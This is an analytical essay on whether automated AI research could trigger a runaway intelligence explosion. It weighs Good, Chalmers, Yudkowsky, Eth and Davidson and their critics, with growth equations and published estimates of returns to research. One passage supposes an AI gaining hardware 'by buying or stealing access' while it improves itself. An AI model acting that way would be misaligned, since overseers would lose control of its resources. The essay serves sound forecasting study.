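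Moore's law and Wright's law perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, then each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29%, and both laws fit the same history. If production stops growing, Moore's law predicts that improvement will continue, while Wright's law predicts that it will slow down. A claim that the curve must continue would require evidence that time alone drives progress, and the data don't show that.

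The study gives Kurzweil some support. Exponential improvement is common well outside computing, although usually slower, and assuming it will continue for some years gives reasonably good forecasts. But the 62 series cover only 10 to 39 years each, and Nagy and colleagues included whatever technologies had good enough records, which may leave out many that failed early. Forecast errors also grew quickly as the forecasts reached further ahead. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents, a fourfold difference. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, about a 27-fold difference.

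One of the six laws, which combined the effects of time and production, fitted past data well but made such poor forecasts that it was dropped from the comparison. Most of the curves for milestones and population have only been shown to fit past data, which is easier than forecasting.

### Kurzweil's formula against real processors

We can now test Kurzweil's own formula for computing, which gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and 10^17 in 2026. The result of the test depends on what counts as a calculation, because a processor can do many more per second if each number has fewer bits (binary digits). Kurzweil had neural networks in mind, so precisions of 8 or 4 bits are fairer to him than the 32 bits common in graphics.

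Nvidia's graphics cards offer a lot of this kind of computing for their price. The table uses the company's specifications and launch prices for the RTX 4090 ($1,599 in October 2022) and the RTX 5090 ($1,999 in January 2025). It omits the doubled speeds Nvidia quotes for networks in which half the numbers are zero.

| Precision | RTX 4090, per $1,000 | Below the formula for 2023 | RTX 5090, per $1,000 | Below the formula for 2026 |
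|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210 times | 5.2 × 10^13 | 2,100 times |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 times | 4.2 × 10^14 | 260 times |
| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13 times | 8.4 × 10^14 | 130 times |

Adjusting for both inflation and the way operations are counted would leave each gap nearly unchanged. Kurzweil used constant dollars, so correcting for inflation since 2000 would shrink each gap by a little under half. But Nvidia counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and a neural network uses both for each connection, so counting by connections would double each gap.

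At 8 bits, the RTX 4090 provides about as many calculations per dollar as the formula gives for 2018, so it launched about four years behind schedule. This is consistent with Kurzweil's claim that even large errors move his dates by only a few years. However, the RTX 5090 offers almost the same number of calculations per dollar, so it launched more than six years behind. Two cards don't establish a trend, and the newer one has much faster memory, which helps with AI. But under the formula, computing per dollar should have grown nearly sixfold between the two launches, and should keep doubling in less than a year from then on.

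## When would machines that design better machines run away?

Slower progress in processors could delay the first machine that can design better machines, but I. J. Good's argument for a runaway is about what happens after that machine exists.

### Good's argument step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs as follows:

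1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The first machine that designs better than people could design a machine better than itself. People built it, so it is no better than the best machine that people can design, and a better designer could beat that best machine. To repeat the step, Good needs another premise, that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but even with this premise, the improvements might shrink so quickly that they added up to very little.

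Good (1962) had described the process in more detail a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because human babies are the product of billions of years of evolution and only the last million produced human forms. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard, but one with the baby Newton's intelligence would cost only slightly more than one with an ordinary baby's. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling below the level of gifted people.

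### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument more carefully and identified the premise it needed. He argued that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead in turn to superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later stage, and added that disasters or deliberate prevention could stop the process.

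To get past human level, AI developers need a method that they can keep extending. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software is also hard to extend, because beyond some point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

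Getting from there to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis holds, each generation adds another 10%, and 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase. If the gains halve each time instead, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above the original designers' level.

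Chalmers thought the gains might even grow. He pointed out that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. But Turing worked when many basic ideas about computing were still undiscovered. His example shows that a better designer can achieve far more at a given moment, but not that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last, which the thesis requires. Most of the later debate did not address this point. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

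The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Felten raised the same problem with chess ratings. To solve it, Chalmers replaces intelligence with a specific ability that feeds back on itself, such as programming, and asks which other abilities would rise with it.

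The thesis also doesn't include a timescale. If each generation took two years, 49 generations would take 98 years, and intelligence would grow exponentially by about 5% a year. That would eventually produce superintelligence, but few people would call it an explosion. Chalmers expected later generations to come much faster because the machines would run on hardware faster than human brains.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

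Faster computing alone could produce a runaway. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a shorter version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers. Once AI systems of human ability do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three months. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, so speed follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

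The calculation assumes that AI systems do all the design work and that every doubling takes the same amount of it. It also assumes that nothing else takes time. If making the new chips added three months to each doubling, the doublings would never come faster than four a year. Growth would then be very fast but only exponential.

Chalmers combined the two ideas by supposing that each generation is twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent. Intelligence would then also become infinite within four years. However, the 49th generation, which completes the hundredfold gain, would have to be designed and built in about 0.2 microseconds, during which light travels less than 70 metres. The example illustrates feedback well, but it is a poor forecast. Yudkowsky's article predicted a singularity by 2021, and he later marked it obsolete.

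### When does feedback overcome diminishing returns?

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Eth and Davidson (2025) relax it in a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks and progress speeds up. If it takes four, they need two months and progress stays at the same pace, because the work has doubled along with the workforce.

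The general case takes one equation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research labour a fixed set of chips can supply, and let R be research effort. With suitable units,

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^k

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^k/A^b. The constant b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If b is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice the effort to improve by the same percentage. The constant k measures how much extra researchers help. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower k means that they partly duplicate one another's work.

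Returns to research, or r, are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. To find r from the equation, suppose that research effort grows exponentially. Software can grow at a steady rate only if R^k/A^b stays constant, so A^b must grow as fast as R^k. Software then doubles k/b times for each doubling of effort, which means that

r = k/b

Now let AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips supply twice as much research labour, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

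dA/dt = A^(1+k−b)

The growth rate is now A^(k−b). If k is larger than b, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, although software keeps improving without limit.

Each doubling takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before. With k = 1 and b = 0.8, this ratio is 0.87, so all the doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If b is 1.25 instead, the ratio is 1.19, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In the table, k is 1 and the first doubling takes one month.

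| b | r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Thousandfold gain after | Millionfold gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 2 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 85 years | 87,000 years |

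Small differences in r near 1 have enormous effects in the long run but modest ones at first. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about four months when r is 1.25 and seven months when it is 0.8. People might find it hard to tell at the time which case they were in.

The value of r determines whether growth runs away, but the speed of growth also depends on k. If k is 0.5 and b is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The whole series of doublings then takes about 15 times as long as the first.

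Sandberg notes that economists have usually chosen equations for knowledge that rule out such explosive growth, partly because they, like Kurzweil, reject the idea of infinite knowledge.

### Why a historical trend cannot settle the matter

Suppose that AI software has doubled every year for decades. If human research effort doubled every 15 months, r is 1.25, and progress will run away once AI systems take over the research. If effort doubled every 9.6 months, r is 0.8, and progress will slow down after the takeover. Both histories produce the same straight line on a logarithmic chart of software, so we can't work out r from the chart unless we also know how much research went into the progress.

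The record of both would still not be enough if smarter designers changed the relationship. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that AI improves at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of its designers. Kendiukhov treats human intelligence as constant, so AI grows exponentially while people design it. He measures this growth by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months. Once AI reaches human level and begins to design itself, its growth rate rises with its own intelligence, and the model's curve becomes infinite about 2.2 years later.

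If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence instead, AI's intelligence grows as a double exponential and never becomes infinite. Both versions give exactly the same curve throughout the period of human design. Kendiukhov adds that if AI took over the design work gradually, growth would begin to speed up before the handover was complete, so evidence might appear sooner. Processor performance is a crude measure of intelligence, and his model leaves out diminishing returns, so the 2.2 years should not be taken as a forecast. But his reasoning shows why even a perfect exponential can't be reliably extended past the handover.

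### A runaway in software alone

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that new chips require factories, which take years to build. Eth and Davidson therefore ask what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed fixed and only software improved. They count nearly everything except the chips as software, including the design of neural networks, training methods, data, and the programs that let a language model use tools or work with other models.

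Their scenario begins with full automation of AI research, with systems that can replace any remote research worker at leading AI companies. These systems would have to choose research questions, design and run experiments, interpret the results and train their successors. If they could do most of these tasks but not all, the equation above would not hold, because people would still limit the pace of the rest, so research effort would not grow in proportion to software.

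Full automation has two separate effects in this account, one of which is a sudden increase in research labour. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a system can run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that automation might shorten this to a month or two. But the first systems might be very inefficient. If one needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts.

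The other effect is the feedback that r measures. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series ends in less than three months. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this to the pace of frontier AI at the time, to which growing hardware also contributed. A fizzle could therefore be as disruptive as an explosion at first, especially as the AI systems would already be very capable. Their best guess was that r is above 1, but they were highly uncertain.

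Assuming fixed hardware makes a runaway look harder than it would be in practice. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, progress with r below 1 settles at a steady growth rate instead of slowing down indefinitely. In the equation, software then grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as hardware. If r is 0.8, software grows four times as fast, so if computing power doubled every two years, software would double every six months.

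Growth would be exactly exponential only if r were exactly 1, which seems very unlikely. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to exponential anyway by adding restrictions when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow. They compare this to the COVID pandemic, when lockdowns and reopenings kept the average number of people each patient infected near 1 for long periods.

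### From a formal infinity to a finite burst

No software can become infinitely good, so r has to fall eventually. Eth and Davidson give two physical reasons for this limit. Signals take time to cross a chip, which limits how quickly hardware can put improvements into effect. A fixed set of chips can also run only a finite, though immense, number of different programs, and one must be the best. At that limit, r is zero because further research can't improve the software. Growth stops accelerating earlier, when r drops below 1.

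This limits the size of the burst much more than it changes the date. If r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes one month, the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 months. If r stayed at 1.25 until software had improved a millionfold and then collapsed, the runaway would end after 7.2 months, about two weeks before the infinity. If r collapsed after a thousandfold improvement instead, the runaway would end after 5.8 months. In reality, r would probably fall gradually, which would stretch out the later doublings.

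The crucial unknown is therefore how far software could improve. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above human level, since people vary widely in ability and humans were just the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science and engineering. Training the first fully automated researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be room to make training more efficient. This is a reasonable argument that the limit isn't close to human level, but it doesn't establish whether software could improve tenfold or a billionfold.

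Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the limit in a simulation. The outcome depends mainly on how much automation speeds up research at the start, how large r is afterwards and how far away the limit is. They use a range of 2 to 32 times for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. They estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress at the current pace into one year. That would be a dramatic change, but far slower than the vertical growth the equation implies.

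### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky later replaced his shrinking doublings with a broader question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much more a mind improves when it uses the gains from one improvement to find the next. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could reinvest by running on more or faster hardware, or by rewriting its own algorithms. He distinguishes such self-improvement from a general economic speed-up. In one that Robin Hanson has modelled, for example, software copies of human brains make the economy double within months, although no copy is smarter than a person.

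Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how soon each neutron leads to new ones, as well as how many. Software improvements resemble the immediate neutrons, because an AI could use a better algorithm almost at once but would have to wait for a new chip factory.

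The factor in a nuclear pile is not the same as r. A pile with a constant factor above 1 grows exponentially, whereas r has to be above 1 for growth to be faster than exponential. Yudkowsky uses the pile only to introduce three positions in the debate:

- **Fizzle.** Ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power. A million copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one, and reinvestment would soon bring almost nothing.
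- **Combustion.** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up as machine labour becomes cheaper, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of it.
- **Explosion.** An AI improves its own software, or gets more hardware by buying or stealing access to it, and each gain quickly pays for a larger one.

Yudkowsky argues for an explosion on the grounds that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each major gain in intelligence. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. People also made all their later progress, from farming to computers, without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself.

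Yudkowsky calls this account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence against the idea that intelligence always becomes exponentially harder to improve, but natural selection is so different from engineering that we can infer little from its pace about b for AI software. His point about brains is stronger because it identifies a feedback loop that has never existed in human history, though this also means we can't use that history to estimate how powerful the loop would be.

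Enrico Fermi, the physicist who led the Chicago experiment, understood how neutrons behave in uranium well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would sustain a reaction somewhere between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation. He proposed that each side in the debate write down the curve of returns it expected, so that people could use the record of past research to rule out some of the curves.

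## Does each further improvement get too hard to find?

Yudkowsky wanted both sides to test their curves against the record of past research. Economists have such a record for several technologies, and it shows improvements getting harder to find. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so this estimate also includes spending on equipment.

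Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but doing this took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.5% a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern in agriculture and drug development. If AI research is similar, each improvement that a machine makes to its successor will take more work than the last.

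### Why falling productivity doesn't settle the question

A runaway requires r, the returns to research, to be above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. That puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold, even though transistors are the most famous example of falling research productivity.

Improvements can get harder to find without slowing progress. In Eth and Davidson's example, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so progress slows only if each doubling cuts each researcher's productivity by more than half. In chip research, each doubling cut productivity by about 13%.

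This means that diminishing returns have to be steep to prevent a runaway, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to rule one out. It doesn't mean that chips could have run away by themselves, because a better chip does not build laboratories or factories. AI software may also have a different r.

### Linear progress and the complexity brake

The AI researcher François Chollet argued that returns do diminish that steeply. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he wrote that science progresses only linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, with about a tenfold increase every 50 years in the twentieth century. He doubted that physics had advanced more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. If so, knowledge grows only logarithmically with effort, and r falls towards zero.

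Chollet supported this with a simulation of a new field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers work one after another, and each makes the most valuable discoveries possible with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. He then imagined an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery speeds up its search for the next, but the value of successive discoveries falls so quickly that its progress slows to almost nothing.

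The simulation's result follows almost inevitably from its assumptions that the supply of discoveries is finite and that researchers take the best ones first. Chollet conceded that progress might be exponential for a while if there were enough big discoveries, and his model can't show how many remain in AI. His claim that progress is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as does Felten's argument from chess ratings. The relevant scale for runaway progress is how much research a fixed set of chips can do, and AI software has been improving roughly exponentially by measures close to that.

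Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that research gets harder as scientists study a natural system more deeply, because they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow research on human cognition. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, and that much of the brain repeats the same patterns.

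Kurzweil's reply argues for a limit on how much information the brain's design contains, but not on how hard it is to work out what the design does. Even a short computer program can be very hard to understand. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but the exchange now matters less for AI, because language models did not come from studying the brain.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, includes the complexity brake among his reasons for doubting a runaway. He still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to program much of this "painfully ourselves". Several of his arguments don't depend on rising difficulty:

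- **Speed is not intelligence.** A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good answer to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce intelligence, but Solomonoff's argument starts with machines that can already do research as well as people.
- **Human intelligence is not a special point.** Walsh sees no reason why progress should take off once machines pass it. But people currently do the research, so the pace can change when machines are able to replace them, wherever human ability happens to lie on the scale.
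- **Some problems are too hard for any computer.** Even exponential growth in computing power is no match for a problem whose cost grows faster than exponentially. Walsh admits that AI often gets by with approximate solutions. People can't solve these problems exactly either, so a machine could be a better designer without doing so.
- **Being good at a task is different from getting better at learning.** Deep learning greatly improved speech recognition, but it didn't improve deep learning, and people had to do that themselves.

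Walsh considered the last of these one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. That argument fairly described AI in 2016, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the question is now how much they contribute.

### Thirty-three million times as many transistors

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in "Against the singularity hypothesis", which Harris (2024) outlines in *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. His reasons for doubt include bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of making discoveries.

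His most striking example is computer hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

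The example is a good reason not to treat growth in transistor counts as growth in intelligence. It is a weaker argument against a runaway in AI research, because more computing power can also run more copies of a system. Once a machine can do one researcher's work, 33 million times as much computing power could run 33 million copies, even if it could not make any of them twice as intelligent. Ord (2026) calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

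How much research the copies would add is uncertain. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If adding more researchers is a poor substitute for having better ones, Thorstad's example becomes somewhat more convincing again.

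Thorstad also corrects the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. The effort had grown enormously, but this doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion much. If machines took over all the design work, Bostrom's assumption of constant effort would make each doubling take half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's series. With the falling productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, so the doublings would still come faster and faster.

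In a comment below Harris's outline, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI objected that once AI can replace most human labour, the growth models Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed become hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns. Thorstad replied that he had counted diminishing returns as one of five reasons for scepticism and had never called them decisive. He found the opposing arguments too weak to overcome all five. Another commenter challenged the idea of bottlenecks, pointing out that if data run short, for example, researchers can look for algorithms that need less.

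Thorstad was right that Chalmers and Bostrom had offered little evidence that the returns were high enough. Researchers have since tried to provide that evidence by measuring r for AI software.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Estimating r requires data on both software progress and research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that few fields have frequent data on both, and begins with one that does, computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures software progress by the reduction in computing power needed to reach the same result, and research effort by the number of papers published in each field.

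Later estimates use data on AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts growth in training efficiency, staff and the supply of chips for experiments at roughly threefold a year each, which makes r about 1. Tadepalli measures efficiency by the cost of running a model rather than training it, because running costs determine how many AI systems a company can afford to use as researchers. He estimates that this kind of efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

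| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI companies | about 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Running costs and staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

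Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because the data are poor stand-ins for what researchers want to measure. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including more academic research would raise r, because academic resources have grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

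Correcting other errors would lower r. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips. Those gains would disappear in a runaway with fixed hardware. But most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training run, and including these might raise r.

Chan and colleagues also calculate what would happen if r stayed at the average that Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else slowed progress. AI progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. However, they set k, which measures how much extra researchers help, at 1.4. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in most models in this field it would make progress at most twice as fast. With k equal to 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would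 take about 23 months.

### Feedback before full automation

These estimates describe runaway progress after AI systems have taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is strong enough while people still do some of the research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%.

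The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey reported in 2026, Anthropic's engineers said using Claude made them about four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But they also think each point is becoming more valuable, so the threshold could still be reached.

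Tadepalli divides progress into two parts. Efficiency is how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. A runaway in his model therefore requires both returns to be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, the return that corresponds to r.

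Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate that. Almost half the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out one of the main obstacles, the need for chips to run experiments.

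### Can researchers replace chips?

Testing an idea in AI research usually requires training a model with it. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, those researchers still have to share the chips available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models.

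*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) centres on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require discoveries to become easier as software improved, and if they did, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce one.

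Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A model based on total computing power gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a runaway possible.

Their second model uses the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

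The data are too weak to show which of the two models is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that computing power for research was always one third of the amount used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is fragile too, since it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

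Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two results, would make a runaway much harder. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes to computing power. With that share, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to be divided by three. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

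Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more and more experiments. This helps if researchers can keep using experiments of the same size, but not if the experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because the same algorithms make those models more powerful too. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

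Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might become better at this than people. But the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when computing power is plentiful than when it is scarce. A 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this continues, AI researchers with a fixed set of chips might discover excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to use them fully.

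Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. This would measure the bottleneck directly, but few organisations could afford to run the test at the scale of the largest models.

### Waiting for the next model

Training also takes time, and a new model can't help design its successor until it has been trained. The largest training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero, as it does in Solomonoff's argument.

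A fixed generation time rules out a mathematical singularity, but it still allows enormous change. Suppose each generation took three months, and the first doubled software's performance, the second quadrupled it, the third multiplied it by eight, and so on. After two years, software would be about 69 billion times better. Such growing gains may not be achievable, but a three-month generation time would not prevent them.

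Companies could also shorten the wait. They can keep improving a model after its main training run, and Eth and Davidson suggest using more efficient algorithms to make the runs themselves shorter. A tenfold gain in efficiency could cut a 90-day run to nine days, but only if the new model used no more effective training than the old one. A company would therefore have to divide each gain between training faster and training a better model, and progress would accelerate more slowly than the simple equation for r implies.

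Some research also has to happen in a particular order, which limits how much a larger workforce can speed it up. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this limit to the usual comparison of software progress and research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that without such a limit, the standard model allows an unlimited number of researchers to make unlimited progress almost immediately, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

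It is risky to apply past values of r to a fully automated company, because nobody has measured how much faster research goes when the workforce suddenly becomes hundreds of times larger. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems.

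## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI causing it?

No company has yet automated all of its AI research, so nobody can measure r under full automation. But AI systems already do part of that research. If the feedback is strong, AI should be improving faster than it did a few years ago, and the contribution of AI systems should explain the speedup.

### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve to its success rate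 at different task lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

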